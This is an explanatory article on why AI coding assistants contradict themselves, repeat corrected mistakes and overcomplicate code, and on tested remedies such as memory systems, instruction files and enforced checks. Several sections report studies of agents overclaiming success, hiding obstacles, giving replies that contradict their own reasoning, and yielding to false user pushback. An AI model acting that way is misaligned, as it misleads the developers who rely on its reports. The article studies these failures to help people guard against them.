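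The right size for a change also depends on the project's age. In an application that has run for ten years, every changed line could break something that no test covers, so a small patch is usually best. In a three-day-old prototype, the developer may prefer the agent to improve the design while it is still easy to change. An agent can't always tell from the files which case applies.

Asking for less code can also make programs less reliable. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid verbose and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, well below the average for the open-source projects. But the share of stages in which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the request to preserve code raised the pass rate. The results may differ because the functions in Zhu and colleagues' experiment were already almost correct,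 while SlopCodeBench's hidden tests included unusual inputs and error conditions. Some of the checks that looked unnecessary may have handled these cases.

The Cursor user proposed limiting bug fixes to five lines and having the agent ask the developer before writing anything longer. Five lines would have been enough for the empty field and the Matplotlib bug. Replacing the NYU diarist's regexes with a proper parser, which the project needed, would have taken more, so the agent would have had to ask first.

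## Why do assistants contradict themselves and repeat corrected mistakes?

The Cursor user whose agent kept overcomplicating small tasks noticed that it agreed with every complaint and then did the same thing again. The same thing could easily happen in the rehearsal-room project. In turn 41, the developer objects to `arrow.now()` and asks the agent to make sure all times in the project are in UTC. The agent agrees, edits three files and reports that all times are now in UTC. In turn 55, it writes reminder-email code that uses local time.

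The agent's agreement in turn 41 is weak evidence that it has understood the problem, because models also agree with users who are wrong.

### Giving way, or changing an answer for a reason

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) describes an early experiment in which ten models changed 46% of their answers on average when a user asked only "are you sure?" Some of those changes may have been improvements. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) distinguish yielding without support from rational updating. A model yields without support if it gives up a correct answer when the user disagrees but adds no information. It updates rationally if it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. By this standard, "We agreed on UTC in turn 3" is evidence because the agent can check it against the history, while "That's wrong, redo it" pressures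 the agent without giving it any evidence.

In one test, four small open models answered factual and mathematical questions. When the user suggested a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers and Qwen3-8B gave up 17.1%. When given a reference note supporting the right answer, Llama corrected 61% of its wrong answers and Qwen corrected 54%. Training a model to resist pressure often made it worse at accepting evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, the trained Llama gave in to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often.

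Even an empty challenge can do some good, because it gives the model a second chance to think. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, expresses the overall effect as a formula:

change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *k*

Here *a* is the model's accuracy before the challenge, *c* is the share of wrong answers it then corrects, and *k* is the share of right answers it abandons. Qwen3-4B started at 66.0% on multiple-choice questions, corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers and abandoned 13.6% of its right ones. The gain is 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about 8 points, because it has far more right answers to abandon. (In practice, Qwen3-4B also gave way less often on an easier set of questions.)

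The gain depended on the model having room to reason, and it disappeared when Lee cut replies off at 96 tokens. Qwen3-4B then corrected only 12.3% of its wrong answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to fix wrong ones. Its questions had short factual answers, for which further reasoning may help less.

Larger commercial models differ widely in how they react to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations on eleven of them, both with and without one line of pushback. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points. Neither kind of pushback had a measurable effect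 on Claude Opus 5. A model's reaction to one kind of pushback therefore doesn't reliably predict its reaction to another.

The same experiment included arithmetic problems with known answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 might both begin their replies with "You're right", but under most kinds of polite pushback, Sonnet usually redid the calculation, and 85% to 94% of its replies with visible working ended up correct. Haiku mostly switched answers without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

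For code, *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* reports how often Gemini models went back on correct work after a mistaken complaint about a patch. On tasks from SWE-Together, the rate was 28.4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 8.9% for the much newer Gemini 4.0 Argon. On tasks from SWE-INTERACT, the newer model did no better (8.6% for Flash-Lite and 10.4% for Argon). A bare complaint lowered the agents' confidence equally whether their work was right or wrong, so a drop in confidence did not indicate a real mistake.

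### Twenty-five turns of disagreement

A developer may object more than once. An earlier benchmark, *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), tested models over five turns. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extended this to 25, with a model playing a confidently mistaken user who had to give a new argument each time. Each conversation began with a question that assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight. The table gives the percentage of 100 conversations in which each model had asserted the falsehood by a given turn. These figures include the few conversations, counted in the first column, in which the model didn't state the correct fact to begin with.

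| Model | No correct answer in turn 1 | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 93 | 97 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 45 | 65 |

These rates are much higher than a developer should expect in ordinary work. Few developers would argue the same false point for 25 turns, and each run ended the first time the model gave way, so it had no chance to recover. The user was also always wrong. *FIGS* (2026) criticizes the five-turn benchmark for this, because a model that never changed its mind, even for a good reason, would get a perfect score. However, the way the user applied pressure made a large difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way by turn 5 in 50% of conversations when the simulated user adapted to its replies, but in only 20% with the older benchmark's fixed script.

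### Refusing and then editing

Agents can also reverse themselves when nobody has said they are wrong. In *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026), a simulated developer asked Codex and Claude Code ten times to refactor the same program (reorganise its code without changing what it does), without ever naming anything to improve. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns.

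Claude Opus 4.8 was the first model to stop refactoring on 50 small programs, in turn 3 on average. When the requests continued, it started again and changed code amounting to another 6.7 times the program's original length. GPT-5.4 added and later deleted an average of 13 functions or other elements per program. Further changes are to be expected when a developer asks for more refactoring ten times, but they leave it unclear which versions the agent would rate as good.

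On larger programs from Java coursework, Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it also claimed that no change was needed. This is the most striking result, but it is less certain because a keyword search identified the claims. The search's published accuracy implies that it flagged about 600 turns across all models, including about 170 with edits. The paper counts those 170 as false alarms when it assesses the search, but as contradictions when it reports the results. Some must be harmless, such as a reply that calls most of the code clean and then improves the rest.

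### "All times are now in UTC"

The agent's report in turn 41 is generated text, like its code, and nothing in the basic loop compares it with the files. Suppose the agent searched for `arrow.now`, found three uses and corrected them all. Another file contains `datetime.now()`, which also gives local time unless it is given a time zone. The search missed that call and the tests passed, so the agent reported that all times were in UTC. Each step was sensible, but the agent had searched only for `arrow.now`, which wasn't enough to support a claim about all times.

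*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines 339 claims that agents withdrew when a user challenged them. About 69.3% of the claims overstated how far the agent had succeeded. The rest misreported what it had observed, misattributed evidence or explained something technical incorrectly. An agent's admission is weak evidence that its claim was false, since agents also back down when they are right, but the researchers compared the claims with the session records. We can't tell from this sample how common false reports are, because it excludes reports that nobody questioned. In the logs that Tang, Chen and colleagues studied, inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the recorded problems.

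Training may contribute, because working code is fairly easy to reward while an accurate account of unfinished work is harder to measure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that when broken tools or missing files made a task impossible, agents sometimes hid the obstacle and reported success. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on a subagent's claims without verifying them, so the main agent may repeat a false report. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the faults it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

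### Asking the agent why

If the developer finds the fourth file and asks why the agent missed it, the model has to work out an answer from the text in its input, because the computation behind its earlier output is over. Depending on the harness, some of its written reasoning may still be in the history, but otherwise the model is in much the same position as an outsider reading the transcript. An answer like "I concentrated on the booking code" may be true or only a plausible guess. The "random reason" that the NYU diarist received for the remaining regexes could have been such a guess. A leading question makes the answer even less reliable, because a model that agrees too readily may accept whatever cause the developer suggests.

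Experiments on pushback provide some indirect evidence. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that traffic lights detect a car's metal, then agreed in turn 12 that they weigh the car. In its reasoning, which Tang, Wei and colleagues could read, the model had identified agreement as a lie and planned to add a correction. It left the correction out of its reply, so to a user it would have seemed persuaded. Where reasoning was available, it still contained the correct fact in 83% of the cases where DeepSeek or Gemini gave way on these false-premise questions, and in 50% of those where Claude Sonnet 5 did.

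The researchers conclude that the models chose to please the user. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because written reasoning doesn't necessarily reveal what determined the reply, but it does show that a model's reply can misrepresent its own written reasoning. Haiku 4.5 did something similar in one of Huang and Zhang's arithmetic tests: it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new, wrong value.

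None of these experiments asked a model to explain a coding error. A developer could test such an explanation by removing the supposed cause and rerunning the turn several times. If the supposed cause is a misleading comment but the agent makes the same mistake without it, the comment was probably not the main cause.

### Advice that doesn't get used

An assistant can agree with a correction in one sentence, even when acting on it may take a lot of work. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use good advice. A model attempted a problem, and if it failed, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tried again, up to ten times.

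Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the level they would have reached by making full use of the feedback. The researchers had another model classify the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after all ten rounds. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, the classifying model attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to Claude's failure to use clear and accurate feedback.

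On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after being told that those options were wrong. It helped to reject answers that a model had already tried, but this only partly solved the problem. The researchers found no link between the problem and the model's confidence or its likely familiarity with the subject. Different models got stuck on different questions, so a fixed set of hard questions doesn't explain it either.

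The model never received the final answer, so some cases of "failure to use feedback" may be ones where it understood the advice but couldn't do the calculation. A correction such as "use `datetime.now(timezone.utc)`" contains the whole answer and should be much easier to follow. Specific feedback did help in the experiment. Llama 4 Maverick scored 73.3% on the competition problems when given detailed explanations and about 47% when told only that its answer was wrong.

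Later results are better, but they come from a different test. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) asked models to improve flawed replies from natural conversations. With the user's feedback, a large model resolved 89% of the problems, up from 70% without it, and a small model resolved 53%, up from 26%.

### More attempts, fewer fixes

When a fix fails, developers often paste in the new error message and ask the agent to try again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly this stops working. They gave 18 models a standard set of short Python problems, with one attempt and up to five rounds of debugging. For most models, the effectiveness of each attempt roughly followed an exponential curve:

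*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ × e^(−*λt*)

*E*₀ is the success rate on the first attempt, *t* is the number of debugging rounds and *λ* is the speed of the decline. For Qwen2.5-Coder, *λ* was 0.46, so its effectiveness had fallen to about 40% of its starting value by the second round. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, *λ* was 1.33, so its effectiveness fell to 26% after one round. Most models lost 60% to 80% of their effectiveness within two or three attempts.

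Part of this decline would happen even if a model stayed equally good at debugging, because the easy bugs get fixed first. Suppose there are 60 easy bugs that a model fixes 80% of the time and 40 hard ones that it fixes 5% of the time. The first attempt fixes 50 of the 100. The second fixes 23% of those that remain and the third only about 10%, although the model's chance of fixing any particular bug has not changed.

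Adnan and Kuhn's other experiment avoids this difficulty. They cleared the conversation partway through and let the model start again from the original problem, with the same total number of attempts. Llama 3.1 8B's final score rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's from 84.1% to 92.1%. All nine models in this comparison did better with at least one of the two restart points tested, though one solved only one more problem. Keeping the failed attempts in the conversation had apparently lowered some models' scores.

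These models are old, and the problems were too easy for the best of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within about two attempts, so there was no decline to measure. It would take a new experiment to find out whether a late-2026 agent shows the same pattern on a hard bug in a large project.

### Mistakes that stay in the history

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found one way that earlier failures can cause later ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total of the numbers as they received words from the list. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, a model given "apple" and then "chair" should answer 12 and then 7. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right.

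Some failure on a long task is unavoidable, because a model that is right on 99% of steps has only an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. But the models' accuracy on each step also fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the planted errors did not automatically make later answers count as wrong.

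The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text also continues a pattern of mistakes.

Earlier mistakes didn't affect Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. These models may have learned in training to aim for the right answer, or they may have ignored the earlier answers and worked out each step from scratch. Removing the history also helped the models that didn't reason. Current coding agents usually reason before they act, so earlier mistakes probably affect them less, though keeping a running total is very different from working on a software project.

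A more recent result suggests that a mistake is also harder to correct when it comes with supporting reasoning. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to some arithmetic problems with wrong ones, either alone or at the end of a full calculation containing one error. Challenging the answer was 29 to 41 points less effective when the faulty calculation accompanied it. Sonnet still corrected the error in 57% of its replies to one challenge and 38% to another. The test covered only 21 groups of problems, and Sonnet ran without extended reasoning. In a coding session, a wrong choice might similarly be harder to correct when it has a convincing justification.

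### Back to turn 55

The correction in turn 41 changed the conversation history and three files, but not the model's weights, so it can affect the reminder code in turn 55 only through the model's input. A new session or a compaction could have removed the correction from that input by then, like the two rules from turn 3.

If the developer's message is still in the agent's context, its wording affects whether the agent keeps following it. "Make sure every time in the project is in UTC" can be read as covering only the times that exist now, and an agent that reads it that way will treat the request as already done. "Use UTC for every time, including in code you write later" is harder to misread.

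The mistake can also come back through the code. The fourth file still contains `datetime.now()`, because the agent reported that everything was fixed and the developer didn't check. If the agent opens that file while writing the reminders, it may copy the call. This could happen even in a new session, and it may be one reason the same kinds of fault recur across sessions in the logs.

### The same request, asked twice

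Assistants can contradict themselves without forgetting anything. Models choose their words partly at random, so two new sessions with identical input can produce different designs. Suppose a model puts cancellations in the bookings table 70% of the time and in a separate table 30% of the time. Two independent sessions will produce different designs 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A developer who sees both may conclude that the agent has changed its mind, but the second session had no access to the first one's choice.

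A model can give different answers to the same question even with the randomness turned down. Lee always took the model's most likely token, but changing how many questions were processed together still changed a few answers where two options were almost tied.

Random variation can also look like a reaction to criticism. When Huang and Zhang asked Haiku 4.5 to answer long arithmetic problems a second time without challenging its first answer, it changed its answer in up to 26% of cases. Some changes that follow a challenge would therefore have happened anyway, so they subtracted the rate of change without a challenge from the rate with one.

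But randomness can't explain most cases of models giving way to users. In all 21 of its independent answers, Sonnet 5 judged it acceptable to clean a wound by pouring water on it, but it reversed itself when a user stated the opposite opinion. In Tang, Wei and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave way in 91% to 93% of conversations at all four randomness settings, though the wording of its replies varied.

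A developer can separate the two by restoring the project and the conversation to the same point and running the request several times, with and without the correction in the history. One good result after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked. If the agent uses local time in 30% of runs with or without the correction, it still has about a one in three chance of getting all of the next three timestamps right.

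## Which remedies have been tested, and do they work?

Putting the UTC rule back into the model's input helps if a compaction or a new session removed it. If the rule was there all along, a second copy may do little, and a check that rejects local times is more likely to help. Overcomplicated code needs other remedies, some of which have measured effects while others are only sensible advice.

### Bringing lost decisions back

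The simplest remedy for forgotten decisions is to write them down in the project, for example, "Store all times in UTC, because local times are ambiguous on the night the clocks go back." This takes a minute, and the agent can read the record in any later session. But the record can go out of date, and the agent may never open it. Two memory systems from 2026 each address one of these problems.

*PROJECTMEM* (Malo and Qiu, 2026) describes a log in which the developer or the agent records every decision, bug and attempted fix. The software never edits old entries. It builds a short summary from the log, and the project's instructions for the agent include reading that summary at the start of each session.

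A new decision can name an older one that it replaces. Suppose the rehearsal-room developer changes the library rule twice:

1. Turn 3, decision A: "No new libraries."
2. Turn 10, decision B: "Arrow is allowed." This replaces A.
3. Turn 20, decision C: "No new libraries, including Arrow." This replaces B.

The summary leaves out every decision that a later entry has replaced, so it lists only C. Replacing B with C doesn't restore A, so C has to state the whole rule. The software also never uses wording to detect conflicts between decisions, so if the entry for turn 20 didn't mention B, the summary would list both the permission and the ban.

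One outside user reported summaries with this kind of contradiction. For the first three months, only the tool's technical description mentioned the feature for recording reversals, and agents used it for 9 of 390 recorded decisions, eight of them in a single session. After Malo and Qiu explained the feature in the agent's instructions, agents used it for 4 of 119 decisions. Malo and Qiu don't know how many decisions reversed an earlier one, so the number that should have used the feature might also be small. In two scripted tests, an agent that had to switch programming languages recorded the reversal correctly both times.

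The system can also warn an agent about fixes that have already failed on a file in the past 30 days. Over six months, Malo and Qiu logged 3,228 events in 27 of their own projects. Of 427 bugs with a recorded fix, 86 had at least one failed attempt first, so a warning might have been useful. But they didn't measure whether any warning changed what an agent did. The system also depends on agents or developers consistently making entries, since they wrote 94% of them deliberately.

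Saha's agent once left its notes unread for a whole run. *Delivery, Not Storage* addresses this problem by making the harness responsible for showing the agent its notes. Each note has triggers, such as a file path, a compaction, or similarity between the note and the current work.

If the developer attached the UTC rule to the booking code as a note, the harness would find that the file path matched the note's trigger when the agent opened `bookings.py` at turn 40. It would then add the note to the model's input, unless it had already done so since the last compaction. If the file had changed since someone wrote the note, the harness would add a warning that the note may be out of date.

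In two runs on a real programming task, the agent received the note the first time it touched the right file, with no false alarms in 75 checks. Those runs took 95 and 102 round trips between model and tools, compared with 114 when the agent ignored its notes, but these are too few runs to measure a saving. The runs without notes also passed the tests, so the experiment doesn't show that the notes improved the code.

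In Saha's long run with 138 compactions, delivering the ten facts took about 240 tokens each time, but the whole run cost 36% more than the run without the memory system, partly because the agent lost track of its task and repeated work. Saha had written the notes beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent would record the right facts itself.

### Do instruction files help?

An instruction file is a simpler way to get a rule into every session. Several experiments have tested whether such files help agents solve programming tasks.

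*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, on 300 tasks from well-known Python projects and 138 from smaller projects whose developers had written their own instruction files. Model-generated instruction files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second. The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these changes was statistically significant, but costs rose by 20% and 23% with the generated files and by about 19% with the developers' files.

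The files did change how the agents worked. Agents used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Descriptions of the project's layout did not help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, July 2026) found much the same with newer models. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of runs without the project's AGENTS.md and 55.6% with it. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. With only 17 tasks, the experiment had a more than 40% chance of missing even a 30-point effect. The failures Khatri inspected are better evidence, because in them the agents chose a poor design or made a subtle programming error that nothing in AGENTS.md would have prevented.

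An earlier study by Lulla and colleagues was more favourable, linking AGENTS.md files to 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens, according to *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026). Khatri suggests that such studies disagree because a file can change the outcome only on borderline tasks, which an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Of 15 tasks that both of Khatri's agents attempted, six were borderline for one agent but not the other.

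That could explain different success rates, but Lulla and colleagues measured time and tokens. Khatri also describes the agents in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* as Claude agents, although three of the four ran other companies' models. A simpler explanation is that the files contain different things. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and the average run took 2,066 seconds instead of 2,689. The comparison covers only five tasks, but one such sentence could plausibly save time, while a long description of the project's folders would add to the cost.

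Another limitation is that these experiments score an agent by whether its code passes the tests for a bug fix or a feature. Most developers want an instruction file to make the agent follow the project's rules, and code that calls `arrow.now()` could pass such tests while breaking two of those rules.

Voria and colleagues tested whether agents follow the rules in instruction files. They collected instructions from 621 versions of these files and had a model write a script to check each instruction against agents' real commits. Only 2,053 of almost 15,000 instructions were included in the final analysis. Many were too vague to test, and others, such as "run the linter", leave no trace in the code. Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions in every commit where they applied and 37.3% in none.

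Measurement errors may explain part of this all-or-nothing pattern. In a manual check of 94 scripts, only 67 tested the instruction correctly, and a faulty script would often give the same wrong answer for every commit. The scripts also examined whole files, so an agent could fail because of older code it hadn't changed. Half of the instructions applied to three commits or fewer, but the pattern remained among those that applied to at least five.

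Following a rule can also lower an agent's score. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested four agents with a one-page rules file in October 2026. Three agents' scores on hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 points, but the score of Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 99.0% to 67.7% because it followed a rule that conflicted with the task.

### Why CLAUDE.md files keep growing

Developers who correct an agent can easily add a line to CLAUDE.md, but few take lines out. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, August 2026) traced 247,694 instructions in files of this kind from 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39.

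Developers seldom delete instructions one at a time. About two thirds of the instructions that disappeared were removed in commits that cut at least three quarters of a file. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through such a rewrite and found that they then started growing again, by 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

Apart from these rewrites, the chance that a developer deletes an instruction halves about every three commits. If a new instruction has a 6% chance of deletion at the next commit, the chance falls to 3% three commits later and 1.5% after another three. At that rate, developers would eventually delete only about one such instruction in four. Chakrabarti estimates that they never delete 74.5% of instructions. If they add five per commit, the file grows by nearly four instructions per commit for as long as the project lasts.

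Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added a rule. A developer who finds "Never cache the price list" can't tell what might break without it. Removing the rule as a test may not show what it does, because another rule may have the same effect. In the worst case, a developer would have to test every combination, and 39 rules have about 550 billion combinations. The data fit this explanation better than the idea that rules go out of date, because in that case developers would delete old rules more often than new ones. But this part of the study only observed what developers did, so it can't establish the cause.

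The proposed remedy is to write the reason next to each rule, in a comment that whoever edits the file next can read but the working agent can't. Chakrabarti tested this in a simulation in which one model maintained another's instructions over 51 rounds. The instructions ended up 211.3% longer than necessary without comments and 1.4% longer with them. The working model met the same share of hidden requirements in both cases.

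The benefit was much smaller for real files. After a model used reconstructed comments to help prune the instruction files of 11 repositories, agents satisfied 44.2% of the relevant instructions, compared with 37.5% when they used the versions that the repositories' maintainers had shortened. The paper's headline gain of 17.7% is the relative difference between these two scores. The original files scored 42.1%, so the model's pruning was only about two percentage points better than leaving the files alone.

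### Rules that the harness enforces

A harness can also check code and reject any that breaks a rule. It might use a linter, which searches source code for forbidden patterns, or a hook that runs before each commit. This works whether the rule has dropped out of the model's input or is still there but the model doesn't follow it.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that turns the rules in an AGENTS.md file into such checks. One model rewrites each rule so that it makes sense on its own, and another writes a program that checks whether the agent follows it. Some programs block forbidden commands, while others search the code or trace which parts of the project import which. When the agent breaks a rule, it receives a message that identifies the rule and, if the fault is in the code, the line. It can then revise its work up to five times.

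Sharma tested the system on 300 bugs, using GPT-5.2 in a harness called OpenCode:

| Result | Rules only in the prompt | Rules also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with no violations | 67.0% | 88.3% |
| Bugs fixed | 53.0% | 57.3% |
| Average time per bug | 328 seconds | 422 seconds |

The gain in the first row comes partly from the method, because the same checks gave the agent feedback and graded its final patches. The gain is real only to the extent that the checks are right, and about one in six of the violations that people reviewed was a false alarm. The system also applies vague rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm", it blocks three competing package managers in every folder, even if the developer meant only one part of the project. However, enforcement also slightly increased the number of bugs fixed, which the official tests measured independently of these checks.

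A third group received comments from a second model instead of from the checks. The published results for this group are identical to the second model's assessment of the same patches: the share of clean patches (50.3%), the count and the average number of violations all match. One result is probably a copy of the other, so the figure is poor evidence that a reviewing model makes compliance worse.

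Some rules are easier to turn into checks than others. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 could write a check for all 823 mandatory rules in the paper's set of contribution policies. Voria and colleagues obtained a script for only 63% of the instructions they considered observable, and many of those scripts were faulty. Instruction files contain a lot of loosely worded advice, which is harder to test than a formal policy.

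An agent can also write a check that is unable to report a failure. In *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* (2026), Claude Code reviewed 30 of its own sessions and proposed 38 automatic checks, but only nine could report a failure as written. Developers should therefore test each check once by deliberately breaking the rule it enforces and seeing whether it reports a failure.

Automation can cause other problems too. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's account of 118 agent failures, describes a timer that kept pulling changes into the project while agents were working. This sometimes caused file conflicts, until the developer added another check to pause the timer.

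Similarly, a harness could count the altered lines to enforce a limit on the size of a change, such as the Cursor user's five lines. The best limit depends on how often the project needs larger fixes.

### Plans, questions and fresh starts

The usual advice for avoiding overcomplication is that developers approve a plan before the agent edits anything. Rejecting a plan takes less work than undoing code, but developers can only object to what the plan mentions. Every staged session in SWE-INTERACT had a plan, so that experiment doesn't show how much plans help.

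A developer can answer a clarifying question with one short reply, but agents seldom ask one. An instruction to ask more often might help with vague requests. It would help less with forgotten rules, because an agent that sees no sign that new libraries are banned has no reason to ask whether they are allowed. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites a finding that agents also become less likely to follow rules as they write more code in a session, which is another reason to keep sessions short.

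When an agent keeps making the same mistake, the developer can start a new session and restate the requirements. Experiments by Laban and colleagues and by Adnan and Kuhn support this, though they tested older models.

A fresh start also discards what the agent learned from its failures. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) tested how much this matters on real Python bugs. A second attempt with no record of the first fixed 29.8% of the bugs that the first had missed. The rate was 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points higher when the agent had some record of the first attempt, depending on the record, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Still, pasting a short note about what failed into the new session takes very little effort.

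### More reasoning

Many agents have a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, July 2026) compared two settings by having agents build the same web application from the same detailed specification. An evaluator tested 14 features. When one failed, the evaluator described the symptom without suggesting a fix and counted this as a correction.

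These are the results for Claude Opus 4.7:

| Setting | Runs | Everything worked the first time | Corrections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 5 | 0.89 |
| Extra high | 18 | 16 | 0.17 |
| High, plus a paragraph about visual design | 6 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Extra high, plus the same paragraph | 6 | 1 | 1.00 |

In the main comparison, the extra reasoning cut total corrections from 16 to 3 and raised the cost by 9% to 29%, which would be well worth it for most developers. But the last two rows show almost no benefit. Asking for a polished interface shouldn't make a model worse at installing packages, and Mehta ran those twelve sessions after the others, so something else may have changed. With six runs per row, chance could also explain part of the difference.

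The study also measured a different kind of fault from the ones developers complain about. More than half of first-time failures were problems with setting up or packaging the application, and the extra reasoning mostly prevented those. The agents had one complete specification and no earlier decisions to remember, and the study did not measure how much unnecessary code they wrote. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, more reasoning made some models' patches longer.

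Mehta also gave some agents a tool for testing the application in a browser. With Opus 4.7, the tool didn't improve the scores, and it raised the median cost by 42% to 68%, mainly because the model had to reread a much longer history. The tool couldn't detect most of the setup problems because they kept the application from starting, which left no interface to test.

### Which remedy would have caught `arrow.now()`?

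None of these studies tested the rehearsal-room example, but they suggest what to expect in turn 40:

| Remedy | Local time | New library | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules in AGENTS.md | Caught if the model follows the rule | Caught if the model follows the rule | A minute to write, then occasional pruning |
| Notes that the harness delivers | More likely, if opening the booking code triggers the note | More likely, if the same trigger delivers the ban | Installing the system and choosing triggers |
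| Approving a plan | Unlikely, since a plan rarely names the exact function | Likely, if the plan lists new libraries | Reading a plan for every request |
| More reasoning | Uncertain | Uncertain | 9–29% more in Mehta's main comparison |
| A check on calls that read the clock | Caught, for the calls it covers | Missed, unless it names Arrow | Writing and testing the check |
| A list of approved libraries | Missed | Caught | An edit for each library the developer wants |

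The developer should start with AGENTS.md, because it takes almost no effort and might prevent the mistake. For a rule as important as the UTC one, a check is worth the extra work.

A short script can enforce the library ban by comparing the project's imports with the approved list and rejecting the commit if it finds `import arrow`. The agent may then switch to Python's own `datetime.now()`, which passes this check, but the code would still store local time. The developer therefore needs a second check that rejects `datetime.now()` without a time zone.

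A test of the stored time would cover more ways of making the mistake, but faulty code will pass it on the many servers set to UTC, where local time and UTC are the same. The developer has to run the test with the machine set to another time zone, such as New York's.
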